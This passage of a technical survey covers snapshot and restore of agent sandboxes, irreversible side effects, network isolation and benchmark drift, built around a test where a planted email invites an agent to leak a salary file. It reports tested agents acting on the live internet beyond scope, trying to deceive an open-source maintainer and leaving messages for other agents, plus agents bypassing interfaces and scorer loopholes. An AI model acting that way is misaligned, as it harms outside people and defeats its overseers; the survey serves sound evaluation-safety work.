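| System | How it saves files | How it recovers running programs | Mean save time | Mean restore time |
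|---|---|---|---|---|
| File copy and repeated commands | Full copy at the start | Restarts the agent and repeats its commands | 313 ms, once per search | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker | Copy-on-write disk | Changed memory of the whole machine | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with file copies | Copies of changed files | CRIU | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Copy-on-write disk | Changed memory of the whole machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
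| E2B | Changed disk data | Changed memory of the whole machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Copy-on-write layers | Fork, with CRIU as a backup | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

Saving and restoring took up 39–51% of the total running time with E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

DeltaBox can also make up to 64 copies of a running agent, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds for each, which would suit a tester who wants many runs from one saved mailbox. But the copies share one virtual machine, and DeltaBox doesn't save the kernel or any files outside the agent's task folder, so an agent that changes a system setting in one run could affect the others. That risk may be acceptable when an agent is fixing software, but a safety test of an agent that might tamper with its machine should give each run its own virtual machine.

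### Crab: skipping snapshots that aren't needed

Crab reduces the overhead of snapshots by taking fewer of them. Many of an agent's turns (exchanges between the model and the environment) only read information and leave nothing new to save. The scaffold can't easily identify these turns, because a command that runs a Python script might change files, start another program or just print some text. The operating system can detect the changes, but it has no record of where each turn begins and ends.

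Crab combines both kinds of information:

1. A relay between the agent and the model's server watches for requests to the model. A new request means that the agent has finished acting on the previous response.
2. Small monitoring programs in the kernel record which files have changed. Crab also checks whether programs have started or stopped, and whether programs that kept running have changed their memory.
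3. Depending on what has changed since the last snapshot, Crab saves nothing, only the files, only the running programs, or both.
4. The save runs while the model is working on its response. If the response arrives first, the relay holds it until the save is complete.

Over 75% of turns needed no snapshot. For Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, 87% of turns needed none, 5% needed a snapshot of files, and 8% needed a full snapshot. Wu and colleagues also labeled 2,063 turns from another agent by hand. Crab had missed no changes in those turns, though it had sometimes taken an unnecessary file snapshot.

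In the mailbox test, Crab might not take a machine snapshot on the turn when the agent reads the planted email, since reading a message may leave the machine unchanged. The conversation does change, and Crab logs it at every turn. The tester can then use the same machine snapshot to restore the moment before or after the agent reads the email, as long as they pair it with the right part of the conversation.

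Wu and colleagues tested recovery on recorded runs in which the agent had succeeded. They crashed the sandbox once in each run, at a random point, then restored it and continued with the recorded model responses, so that randomness in the model's output could not affect the result. They counted a recovery as correct if the run still passed the benchmark's own check.

On Terminal-Bench, restoring only the conversation worked in 8% of runs for the agent iFlow and 13% for Claude Code. Restoring the files as well raised these figures to 42% and 28%. With Crab, every run recovered correctly. On SWE-bench, restoring the conversation and files was always enough, because the benchmark checks only the final software patch and its tasks rarely depend on programs that keep running. The mailbox test would not need saved memory either if its mail tool read everything from disk each time, but it would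 if a mail program ran throughout.

An incomplete restore can also change what the agent does. In a separate experiment on 50 tasks, Wu and colleagues let a live model continue after the restore. With the conversation and files restored, it completed 34% of the tasks, compared with 48% when the run continued with recorded responses. The researchers explain that a live agent may notice something is missing and try to fix it, which disturbs the run further. Even a successful repair would be a problem in a safety test, because an agent fixing its mail program is no longer in the situation the tester wanted to study.

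When the scaffold runs inside the sandbox, Crab ignores changes to the scaffold's memory, which happen at almost every turn and would otherwise trigger constant full snapshots. After a restore, the scaffold may therefore be a few turns behind the files. If it carried on from there, the agent might forward the salary file a second time. To prevent this, Crab answers the scaffold's repeated requests from its log, without carrying out the actions again, until the scaffold has caught up.

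Even with one crash per task, running times with Crab stayed within 1.9% of those for uninterrupted runs. Taking a full snapshot after every turn made runs up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a computer.

### Planarian and TClone

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers state that DeltaBox and Crab don't handle. It combines CRIU and ZFS snapshots with a log of the agent's calls to outside services. For each call it can reverse, such as a change to a database, it records an action that would undo the effect. A rollback restores the machine and runs these actions in reverse order. CRIU normally has to save all of a program's memory the first time after a restore, because Linux no longer has a record of which parts have changed. Planarian resets that tracking, so later saves can stay small. It added 1–3% to completion times in tests on system and database administration.

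*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) copies a live desktop, including its open windows and browser sessions. The copies share memory with the original and can start running before the system has finished writing the snapshot to disk. Making 16 copies took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 seconds using CRIU alone.

### What goes wrong on restore

Network connections often fail after a restore because the computer at the other end has not been rolled back too. Each side keeps track of what it has sent and received, and these records no longer match. Two copies of one machine may also try to use the same connection. Firecracker's documentation therefore doesn't guarantee that a restored machine will still be connected. TClone rebuilds connections between programs inside the desktop and closes those to outside services, while Chai and colleagues close all connections when they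 restore a checkpoint. In the mailbox test, the mail program would have to log in again, and if the login failed, the agent would see an error that was not in the original run.

Graphics can also be hard to save and restore. Liu and colleagues could not reliably restore the state of QXL, a virtual graphics card, so they switched to a program that draws the screen in the virtual machine's ordinary memory. Each memory snapshot then includes the display. In TClone, the software that manages windows runs inside the container, because a snapshot of the container would leave out the windows and the clipboard if that software ran on the host.

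A restored machine's clock can also be wrong. A Firecracker microVM resumes with its clock set to the time of the snapshot, even if that was weeks ago. If a time service then corrects the clock, the jump forward may make timeouts expire immediately. In the mailbox test, the jump could move the clock past the June 12 deadline in the planted email. If nothing corrects the clock, it won't match dates from outside services, and a model might also infer from the mismatch that it is in a test.

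Machines restored from the same snapshot can produce the same "random" numbers, because the snapshot includes the seeds their programs use to generate them. AWS warns customers that any unique IDs, secrets or random starting data created before the snapshot will be the same in every copy.

Brooker and colleagues explain the consequences, which are most serious for encryption. Common encryption methods need a new number for each message, and reusing a number with the same key breaks their protection. Services also use unique IDs to recognize repeated requests, so that a program can safely resend one. Suppose 200 copies of the mailbox use one simulated mail server, and each gives its first outgoing message the same ID. The server might accept one message and discard the other 199 as repeats, and a scorer that counted messages on the server would miss nearly all the leaks.

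Operating systems can fix part of this. When Firecracker restores a microVM, it writes a new random identifier into the machine's memory and sends a notification. According to Firecracker's documentation, Linux has supported this feature since version 5.18 and uses the identifier as a source of fresh randomness. But AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024) points out that encryption libraries such as OpenSSL have their own random number generators, which don't check for the notification. Brooker and colleagues propose letting a library mark the memory that holds its generator's data. Linux would erase that memory before the snapshot, and the library would detect this after the restore and fetch new random data.

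Machines restored from the same snapshot share a memory layout. Operating systems normally load programs at unpredictable memory addresses, which makes some attacks harder. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that an attacker could learn the layout from one copy and use it against another. In a test of hacking skill, an attack that depends on a guess about the layout might work in every run from one snapshot and in none from another.

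Shared random numbers make runs more alike, which can help a tester but can also hide important variation. For example, the mail tool that lists only ten messages might show the planted email in all 200 runs from one snapshot, or in none of them. A tester can avoid both problems by giving encryption software fresh randomness and deliberately choosing the seeds of other programs.

### Testing whether a restore was faithful

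Researchers check restored machines in several ways. Chai and colleagues confirm that the services respond and that they can take a screenshot. They also compare what the agent would see, and the score it would get, before and after the restore. Liu and colleagues compare screenshots, with a looser standard for applications whose content changes by itself. DeltaBox's file system passed all 61 checks that Dong and colleagues ran, including difficult cases such as a file that a program has deleted but still has open.

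These tests can catch many faults, but Chai and colleagues caution that their own tests "do not constitute proof of complete state equivalence". Machines in different states can pass the same test. A screenshot of the inbox doesn't show that a login is about to expire or that a background job will start in ten minutes. Two restored mailboxes could look identical and get the same score, then diverge 30 steps later when the mail program tries to reconnect.

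Comparing every byte of memory would not settle the question either. A well-designed restore changes some data on purpose, for example by closing old connections and supplying new random numbers, so someone would have to decide which differences matter. Even identical machines can behave differently later if one receives a reply from an outside service sooner than the other.

For a safety test, it may be more useful to check whether the restore changes the agent's behavior. The tester could let some runs continue uninterrupted, and save and restore others just before the planted email. If the agent forwarded the file in 20% of the uninterrupted runs but only 5% of the restored ones, with enough runs to rule out chance, the restore would be affecting the result. Similar rates would be some evidence that the restore doesn't affect this one behavior, though a small effect could still go undetected.

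### What evaluation frameworks save today

Safety evaluation frameworks save much less than these research systems. UK AISI designed Inspect's checkpoints so that evaluations lasting hours or days can continue after a crash. Each checkpoint holds the agent's messages, the history of the run and selected folders from the sandbox. By default, the only sandbox folder Inspect saves is the user's home folder, and it always leaves out folders named ".cache". To resume a run, Inspect starts a new container, runs the task's setup script and copies the saved folders back.

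The choice of folders to save can therefore affect the result. Suppose the mail tool stores its messages outside the home folder. After a crash, the setup script would put the original 40 emails back in the inbox, while the restored conversation would show that the agent had already sorted 25 of them.

By default, Inspect saves a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens. The tester can choose another interval, measured in tokens, turns or minutes. Inspect saves only between turns, so a command that runs for ten minutes delays the next checkpoint. If a save fails, the evaluation normally continues with a warning.

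For security reasons, Inspect also won't restore some files, such as a program with the setuid permission, which lets anyone who runs the program use its owner's privileges. If an agent creates such a program in a saved folder while trying to take control of its machine, Inspect can't resume the run. A tester studying that behavior could therefore lose the run if it crashes.

Inspect's checkpoints don't save process memory, so they resemble one of the methods Wu and colleagues tested, which restored only the conversation and files. That method always worked on SWE-bench but failed in most Terminal-Bench runs, so Inspect's checkpoints should be more reliable for tasks that don't need programs to keep running.

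METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs Inspect evaluations on a platform called Hawk. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* explains that checkpoints are off by default. Once a tester turns them on, Hawk saves one every ten minutes, but it includes files from the sandbox only if the task or the tester specifies which folders to save. The agent's code must also support checkpoints, and most agents' code doesn't yet. An unsupported agent produces no checkpoints and no error message, so METR recommends a short trial before a long evaluation. If the scoring code crashes, Hawk can also resume the run with a corrected version, without repeating the agent's work.

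Recovering from a crash requires only the latest checkpoint, but someone investigating a leak wants the state just before the agent acted. If each step takes five seconds and checkpoints are ten minutes apart, the agent takes 120 steps between them, so the nearest checkpoint may come from long before it opened the planted email. Inspect deletes its checkpoints once an evaluation finishes successfully, unless the tester changes that setting, while Hawk keeps them until someone removes them. A tester who expects to investigate failures can save a checkpoint after every turn and keep them all. This takes more storage, and the checkpoints still won't include the mail program's memory.

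## Effects that a rollback cannot undo

Suppose the office agent's mail program uses a real mail server, and the agent forwards the salary file to the outside address. The tester then restores the snapshot from just before the agent opened the planted email. The sent folder is empty again and the restored conversation doesn't mention the file, but the recipient still has it.

### The output commit problem

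A rollback restores only the saved state. If that state includes both the sender and the receiver of a message, both return to a point before the message was sent. A receiver outside the saved state keeps a message that the sender has no record of sending. In distributed systems, where several computers work together by exchanging messages, this is known as the output commit problem.

A system that only needs to recover from crashes can solve this by holding each outgoing message until it has saved a state that includes the decision to send it. If the machine then crashes, it resumes from a state that records the message.

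A tester who rolls back on purpose wants the mailbox as it was before the agent decided to forward the file. For the rollback to undo the forwarding, the mail system would have to hold every message until the tester had finished with the snapshot, which could take weeks. Many requests can't wait that long. For example, an agent that requests a web page needs the reply before it can continue.

Outside effects can also affect the restored test. Suppose someone at the outside address replies, "Thanks, got the file," and the reply arrives in the restored mailbox before the agent has opened the planted email. The second run no longer has the same inputs as the first. The agent might conclude that sending the file again would do no harm, or it might become suspicious.

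A later action can reverse some effects, as Planarian does with changes to a database, but no action can undo the fact that a person has read an email. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, describes another example, which ABC News reported in August. An AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not reverse the change.

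### Why agents make the problem worse

An ordinary program can safely resend a request by reusing its unique ID. A payment program, for example, saves each transfer's reference number before contacting the bank. If it crashes and tries again, the bank recognizes the number and doesn't pay twice. This works only if the second request matches the first.

After a restore, an agent writes its request again, and the wording can change even at temperature 0. In the first run, the office agent might write, "Here is the salary file for the audit." In the second, it might write, "As requested, I've attached the salaries." Both emails do what the attacker wanted, but a server that blocks only exact duplicates will deliver both.

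The scaffold could assign the reference numbers itself, but it would need a rule for deciding when two requests count as the same. If it calculated the number from the text of the email, the reworded message would get a new number and be sent. If it used the email's position in the run, the server might discard a harmless message to a colleague because the first email in the earlier run had gone to the attacker.

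In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to payments after a restore. They ran the coding agent Claude Code with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and connected it to a simulated bank that used reference numbers to detect duplicates. They saved the agent's state just before a transfer and restored it afterwards. All ten trials produced a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restore produced none.

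The comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates, at least for this agent and bank. It doesn't show how often rewording alone would defeat duplicate detection, because the reference numbers were random. An ordinary program that drew a new random number after a restore would also pay twice. The researchers used Claude Code's own checkpoints, which restore the conversation, and did not test snapshots of the whole machine.

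User reports suggest that the problem is common outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues found complaints or warnings about the side effects of tool calls for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. Users complained of duplicate emails from CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit warns that rewinding a session cannot undo effects on outside services.

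A rollback can also restore permissions that an agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues tested this with an approval that was valid for one action. After a restore, the agent held the approval again and had no memory of using it. A server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it a second time in both trials, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Two trials are very few, but the result follows from the design, since a server with no record of past approvals cannot recognize a used one.

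The same applies to any password or access token in a tester's snapshot. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. A credential revoked on an outside server stays revoked after a rollback, because the rollback doesn't change the server. The drawback is that an agent restored from an old snapshot may no longer be able to log in.

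Zheng and colleagues propose a defense, also called ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log:

- If the request had the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the recorded reply without repeating the action.
- If the purpose was different, ACRFence would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch.
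- If the request reused a spent credential, ACRFence would warn the agent before it acted.

In the mailbox test, the reworded email to the attacker would then get the old reply instead of going out as a second copy. The paper does not include an implementation of ACRFence, so it has no data on how often the second model would misjudge a request. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might also fool that model. Even a working version would leave the first email with its recipient.

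### The July 2026 incidents

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents that the institute was testing in July 2026 acted against real people and organizations. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. To measure their full abilities, it had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and given the agents access to the open internet, partly so they could download tools.

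In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

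The agents had used a connection that the testers had given them and had not escaped from their virtual machines, so better isolation between the agents and the host computer would not have prevented the incident. The activity began on July 25. On July 28, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

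Restoring the virtual machines could not have undone what the agents did on GitHub, which hosted the project. UK AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted.

The agents also affected one another through the public internet. One left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Starting each run on a new virtual machine would not have removed these traces, so the ten runs should not count as ten independent cases.

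UK AISI gives several reasons for the behavior. The task was hard, nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which discusses this case and an incident of the company's own, blames both failures of operational security and the model's willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

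UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume after three changes. The institute had tightened its controls on internet access, which testers must now justify for each evaluation. It had also added monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and reviewed the design of its evaluations, including whether agents can solve each task by the intended route.

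OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites another security incident, in July, involving its models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign of growing risk. OpenAI also says that the evaluation company Irregular told it on July 29 about an incident involving its models in hacking exercises. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, which shows that one faulty environment can affect tests for several developers.

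### Choosing what an agent can reach

Testers can limit an agent's outside effects by controlling which services it can reach. The five main designs differ in what they let out, how well a run can be repeated and how closely the test resembles real use. The first four depend on a sandbox that blocks every other route to the internet.

| Design | What can escape | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
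| No network | Nothing over the network | High, because no outside reply can vary | Low if the task normally needs the internet |
| Recorded responses | Nothing during the test | High for recorded requests; new requests have no answer | Good for reading fixed pages, poor once the agent changes something |
| Self-hosted copies | Nothing, if the copies are also cut off from the internet | High, if the tester saves and restores the copies too | Real software, but limited content and no real users |
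| Simulated services | Nothing, if the simulator has no internet access | High with fixed code, lower if a language model writes the replies | Varies with the quality of the replies |
| Live access with approval | Anything the reviewer approves, including by mistake | Low | High, apart from the delays |

Cutting off the network is the simplest design, and it suits tasks that need only local files and programs. In the mailbox test, however, the agent would get an error when it tried to send the salary file. The tester could count the attempt as a leak, but could not see what the agent would have done if the file had been sent. In a test of hacking skill, an agent that couldn't download its usual tools might look less capable than it is.

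Recorded replies let an agent use a website without contacting it. The testing software saves the site's replies in advance and returns them when the agent makes the same requests. Khatchadourian warned that the agent may make a request the recording doesn't cover, such as a reworded search. Recorded replies also don't reflect the agent's own actions. If the agent sends an email and then checks its sent folder, it may get a list that was recorded earlier and doesn't include the email.

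Testers can self-host a copy of a service by running the real server software inside the sandbox, as OSWorld 2.0 does with websites. The software responds to whatever the agent does, and testers can save its state in the same snapshot as the agent's machine. The service's contents are harder to copy. A private version of GitHub could hold a few dozen projects, but it would not have the millions of users who make the real site both useful to an agent and vulnerable to one.

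A simulated service only imitates the real one. AgentDojo does this with ordinary code, which gives the same reply each time but handles only the actions its programmers anticipated. A language model can generate a reply to almost any request. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used such a simulator to study the UK AISI incident without executing any of the agents' tool calls, so an attack could continue without putting anyone at risk. But this made the tool results less realistic, and GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that they were fabricated.

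Live access with approval lets an agent use the real internet but holds some or all of its requests until a person has checked them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers agents in ordinary use. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it advises human approval where mistakes could have serious consequences, including when data leaves the network.

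Having a reviewer approve each outside request is hard at scale. If 200 mailbox runs each make ten requests, and each review takes 30 seconds, the reviews take almost 17 hours. The delays could also trigger timeouts, and two reviewers might decide differently about the same email. A rollback can't recall a request once a reviewer has approved it.

Testers can combine these designs. An agent that needs the internet only to download tools could use a local copy of the software packages, with no connection to anything else. The Australian Signals Directorate also cautions testers against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, so testers should use these controls as well as instructing the agent to stay within scope.

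A self-hosted mail server is probably the best choice for the mailbox test. The attacker's address can be an account on that server, and one snapshot can cover both the server and the agent's machine. Restoring the snapshot removes the forwarded email from the sent folder and the attacker's inbox. The tester needs to copy the results elsewhere first, because the rollback also erases the evidence that the agent leaked the file.

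## How benchmark environments decay and are repaired

Testers reuse a benchmark for months or years to compare new models with old ones. The comparison fails if the tasks change in the meantime. Tasks can change even when nobody edits them, because the websites, software and data they depend on keep changing, which is called environment drift. If the mailbox test used a real cloud drive, for example, the provider might move the sharing button to another menu. A new model that couldn't find the button would fail to send the salary file and would look safer than its predecessor.

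The best-documented cases come from benchmarks of computer use and programming, whose maintainers have published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Most of these benchmarks measure ability, but they have the same parts as a safety test.

### OSWorld and its virtual machines

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld in April 2024. Most testers use 361 of its tasks, which ask an agent to do something on a Linux desktop, such as adding page numbers to a document. Each task combines a base image with its own configuration steps:

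1. The testing software starts a virtual machine from the base image, which contains the operating system and the applications.
2. It downloads the task's files and opens the right programs. For some tasks it also presses keys to reach the starting point.
3. The agent works until it reports that it has finished or runs out of steps.
4. A scoring function examines the final state of the machine, often by comparing a file with a reference copy.

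Everyone who downloads the OSWorld image gets the same disk, which in theory makes runs almost reproducible. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing the benchmark, but companies and researchers who used it reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repair, which took about ten people roughly two months.

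Many of the problems came from outside the image. OSWorld's machines have internet access, and Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the tasks rely on live data. The car rental site Budget.com began showing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. NBA.com refused connections from some locations. Speedtest.net removed the option to export results as a file, which one task required. Booking tasks stopped working when their dates passed or the venue was full.

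Setup steps could also fail because of timing. One task asks the agent to copy a screenshot to the position of the cursor in a document. During setup, the testing software opened the document and pressed the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to move the cursor to the ninth line. If the word processor was still loading, it missed the key presses and the cursor was in the wrong place when the agent started, so an agent that followed the instruction correctly could fail. A memory snapshot taken after the setup would have avoided this.

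Disk snapshots caused a delay when XLANG Lab moved the benchmark to Amazon's cloud. The cloud service copied data from the stored image only when a program first read it, so the LibreOffice office suite took a minute to open the first time. The lab cut the image from 50 GB to 25 GB and adjusted the disk settings to shorten the delay.

The task files and reference answers were on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads whenever too many people fetched them. One laboratory's evaluation could therefore fail because others were running the same benchmark. XLANG Lab moved the files to Hugging Face.

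The last problem was that testers who found a broken task had little reason to report it, so many corrected only their own copies. Some changed tasks to get higher scores, according to XLANG Lab. If two laboratories test agents that each solve 180 tasks, one might count all 361 tasks and report 49.9%, while the other drops 20 that it considers broken and reports 52.8%. Both would call the result an OSWorld score, so a reader would conclude that the second agent is better.

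### What the 2025 repair did and didn't fix

XLANG Lab repaired each kind of fault differently. Where a website's layout had changed, it rewrote the scoring function to check the page's address instead of its internal structure. It replaced some heavily protected sites with similar ones, for example using Ticketek instead of the ticket seller SeatGeek. Setup now waits for a program to open before starting the next step. The lab also marked the tasks most likely to break again.

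Some of these repairs only postpone the next failure. For booking tasks, the lab extended the period in which an agent could find a free date, from four months to eight or more, but the longer period will also end. In the longer term, the lab planned to build its own web pages for tasks that depended on outside sites.

To deal with private corrections, XLANG Lab offered to run other teams' agents itself and list the results on a separate leaderboard. It can run up to 50 machines at once, so an evaluation that used to take more than ten hours now takes minutes. Entries on this leaderboard share one environment, though a live website can still change between entries.

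The repair also made it harder to compare old and new scores. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed scoring functions, and rewrote instructions only when it had to, to keep scores continuous. But Epoch AI, in an independent review, found that the July 2025 release had also changed most of the instructions. About 10% of them changed again afterwards. If such changes made 15 formerly impossible tasks solvable, an agent that could do all 15 would gain about 4 percentage points without any improvement in the model.

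Readers can't tell from the name OSWorld which version of the benchmark a score refers to. XLANG Lab put the corrected tasks in the same place as the old ones, and Epoch AI notes that many people still call the benchmark plain OSWorld. Epoch AI also describes continual editing as highly unusual for a benchmark that isn't meant to change. XLANG Lab had good reason to edit the tasks, because no agent could complete some of them as written, but scores didn't come with a record of the edits behind them.

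Epoch AI also looked for remaining errors. One of its reviewers inspected every task and another checked a sample. They judged that about 10% of tasks had serious errors, which they consider a normal rate for AI benchmarks.

Two of their examples show that drift is only part of the problem. In one task, the agent has to find a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor. The scoring function checks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. In another, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The sheet starts at 260%, and the scoring function checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. This error doesn't depend on the internet, so even a perfect copy of the machine would contain it.

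### OSWorld 2.0 brings the websites inside

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a successor in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes 108 tasks, half of which would take a skilled person more than about 1.6 hours. The best agent they tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks.

The new benchmark replaces live websites with 31 that testers host themselves. MailHub stands in for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack and VaultBank for an online bank. Each site keeps its contents in a structured data file. The testing software writes the starting contents before a run, and the scorer reads the final contents afterwards, along with any files the agent uploaded. To reset a site, the tester restores the starting contents. The sites give each agent an identifier and store its data separately, so several agents can use one copy of MailHub without seeing each other's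 messages.

The starting contents describe one consistent user. If an expense claim refers to a flight, the airline's receipt is in the mailbox, the charge is in the bank account, and the dates and amounts agree. Yuan and colleagues adapted real documents where they could and invented records only where privacy or control required it.

Hosting the sites lets the designers decide when something changes. In ten tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. In one, the agent must complete a purchase order according to rules a manager has posted in TeamChat. During the run, a message makes an exception for one item, and a later message raises the limit on hardware spending and names a different supplier. An agent that reads the rules only once will fill in the form incorrectly.

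The same method would suit the mailbox test, where the planted email could arrive halfway through the sorting. Triggering the email's arrival by an event, such as the agent's tenth action, would be more reliable than using a clock, because the model server's speed varies.

OSWorld 2.0 scores only the final state, so agents can take different routes to the same result. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. Ordinary code checks most of them, and a language model judges the rest, for example by deciding whether an email is suitable for its recipient. The model's judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. In a test on 20 tasks, the best judge model agreed with human reviewers on 98.5% of these checkpoints.

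A score based on the final result can miss harm along the way. For some tasks, Yuan and colleagues therefore produce a separate safety report, which doesn't affect the score. It draws on eight checks. Four of them look for damage or exposure:

- The agent has put planted fake passwords or keys into something it produced.
- It has used too much disk space.
- It has corrupted, overwritten or deleted the user's documents.
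- It has left unsafe or unexpected programs running.

The other four detect weakened security: changes to the rules on who has administrator rights, additions to privileged user groups, ways around an application's sandbox, and open access to the display.

One task shows why the separate report is useful. The agent has to upload a software project to GitLab, a code-sharing site, and the project contains a settings file with a secret key. An agent that uploads everything completes the task as asked but also publishes the key. In another run, an agent saw that the machine had only 398 MB of disk space left, but it downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway and filled the disk.

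Several of the checks examine what the agent leaves behind, so an agent that gave itself administrator rights and later removed them might pass. Yuan and colleagues also analyzed 216 trajectories from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about 14% of them, the agent read hidden data, such as the browser's internal records of a page. In a third, it bypassed the visible interface, for example by changing system settings or forcing a program to close. Claude Opus 4.7 did this on 45 of 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 27. These figures come from one run per task, and not every shortcut would harm a user. Still, a scorer that checked only the finished work would have missed most of the shortcuts.

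### What self-hosting costs

Self-hosted websites don't add CAPTCHAs, block visitors or change their layout overnight. They also keep an agent's actions away from real customers, as long as the agent stays on them. In OSWorld 2.0, however, the agent can also search and browse the open web, so outside information can vary between runs and the agent can still affect real services. A safety test that copied this design would need to block or control that access.

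The copies are less realistic than the originals. Yuan and colleagues renamed most of the sites, partly so that an agent that closed a tab wouldn't go to the real Gmail by mistake. A model that has learned a lot about Gmail then has to work with an unfamiliar program, and the strange name may also lead it to infer that it is being tested. The researchers warn that agents may eventually learn to exploit quirks of the self-hosted sites that real sites don't have.

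Someone also has to build and maintain 31 websites, and the sites' code can have its own faults. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label runs from four models, and people checked the labels. Depending on the model, 31% to 43% of runs were labeled as having a possible mismatch between what the agent saw or was meant to achieve and what the environment or the scorer recorded. The label covers everything from expired sessions and missing files to random differences, and it doesn't prove that the environment caused a failure. Still, these results suggest that bringing websites inside the sandbox replaces some problems with others.

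The new benchmark's main improvement on the first OSWorld may be how it handles corrections. Each official release specifies the exact versions of the tasks, websites, testing code and virtual machine images. When the maintainers correct something, they publish a new release and leave the old one unchanged. Each run records which release it used, and Yuan and colleagues advise against comparing scores from different releases. A laboratory can still repair a task privately, but its results will no longer carry the official version label.

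### Websites that stay the same

WebArena, an older benchmark of web tasks, ran its websites in containers from the start, so the sites didn't drift. Many of its scores were still wrong. *WebArena Verified* kept the containers and audited all 812 tasks, rewriting unclear instructions and repairing scorers that didn't match the task.

The original scorers often checked whether an agent's answer contained particular text. The audit replaced this with comparisons suited to the type of answer, so that two ways of writing the same date or price can match. For tasks that change something on a site, the new scorers also check the site's stored data. *WebArena Verified* tested only one agent, for which these repairs reduced the number of correct results marked as failures by about 11%.

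A safety scorer that searches for text can make the opposite mistake. In the mailbox test, it might search outgoing emails for the name of the salary file. If the agent pasted the salaries into the body of a message instead of attaching the file, the scorer would report no leak.

A frozen website also becomes less like the real one as the real one changes. To measure how much a site's design can matter, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six designs, most of them modeled on different periods of the web. The content and tasks stayed the same across designs, but the steps to complete a task could differ. In one design of the news site, for example, an agent has to click an icon to reveal the search box.

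The effect depended on how the agent saw the page. When the open model Qwen3-VL 8B worked from screenshots with labels on the items it could select, its success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across designs, so a redesign alone could change its score by almost 19 percentage points. When it read the page's code instead, the range was 20.4% to 27.8%. These are small models, so the figures may not apply to the strongest agents, but they show that comparing runs from before and after a redesign can be misleading.

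Ishmam and Marino give two reasons for not testing agents on old pages from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of websites. The archive holds only the pages it saved, so an agent that follows an unsaved link or enters a new search gets an error. It also limits how quickly visitors can request pages, which rules out large tests. Ishmam and Marino instead built their own working sites, modeled on archived pages. Building six designs of each site made it about six times as expensive as an ordinary benchmark site.

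### Containers that change when someone rebuilds them

A container image is built from a recipe, a short file that lists what to install. Many recipes use what programmers call floating versions: they name a program without giving its version, so the build installs whatever version is newest that day. Two testers who use the same recipe six months apart can end up with different software.

Cursor, an AI coding company, describes a case from SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repair tasks in several programming languages. The task is based on a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container. But the container image dated from after jq's developers fixed the bug, so the installed copy didn't match the broken code that the agent had to repair. An agent could waste time on this mismatch, or conclude that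 a fix already exists and go looking for it.

Testers can write exact version numbers into the recipe, but a rebuild will fail if a package's publisher has since removed that version. Keeping the finished image and identifying it by its digest is more reliable. The mailbox test would then use the same mail program next year, even if the program's publisher had released updates. The saved image would also keep any mistakes its builders made.

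### Answers left inside the image

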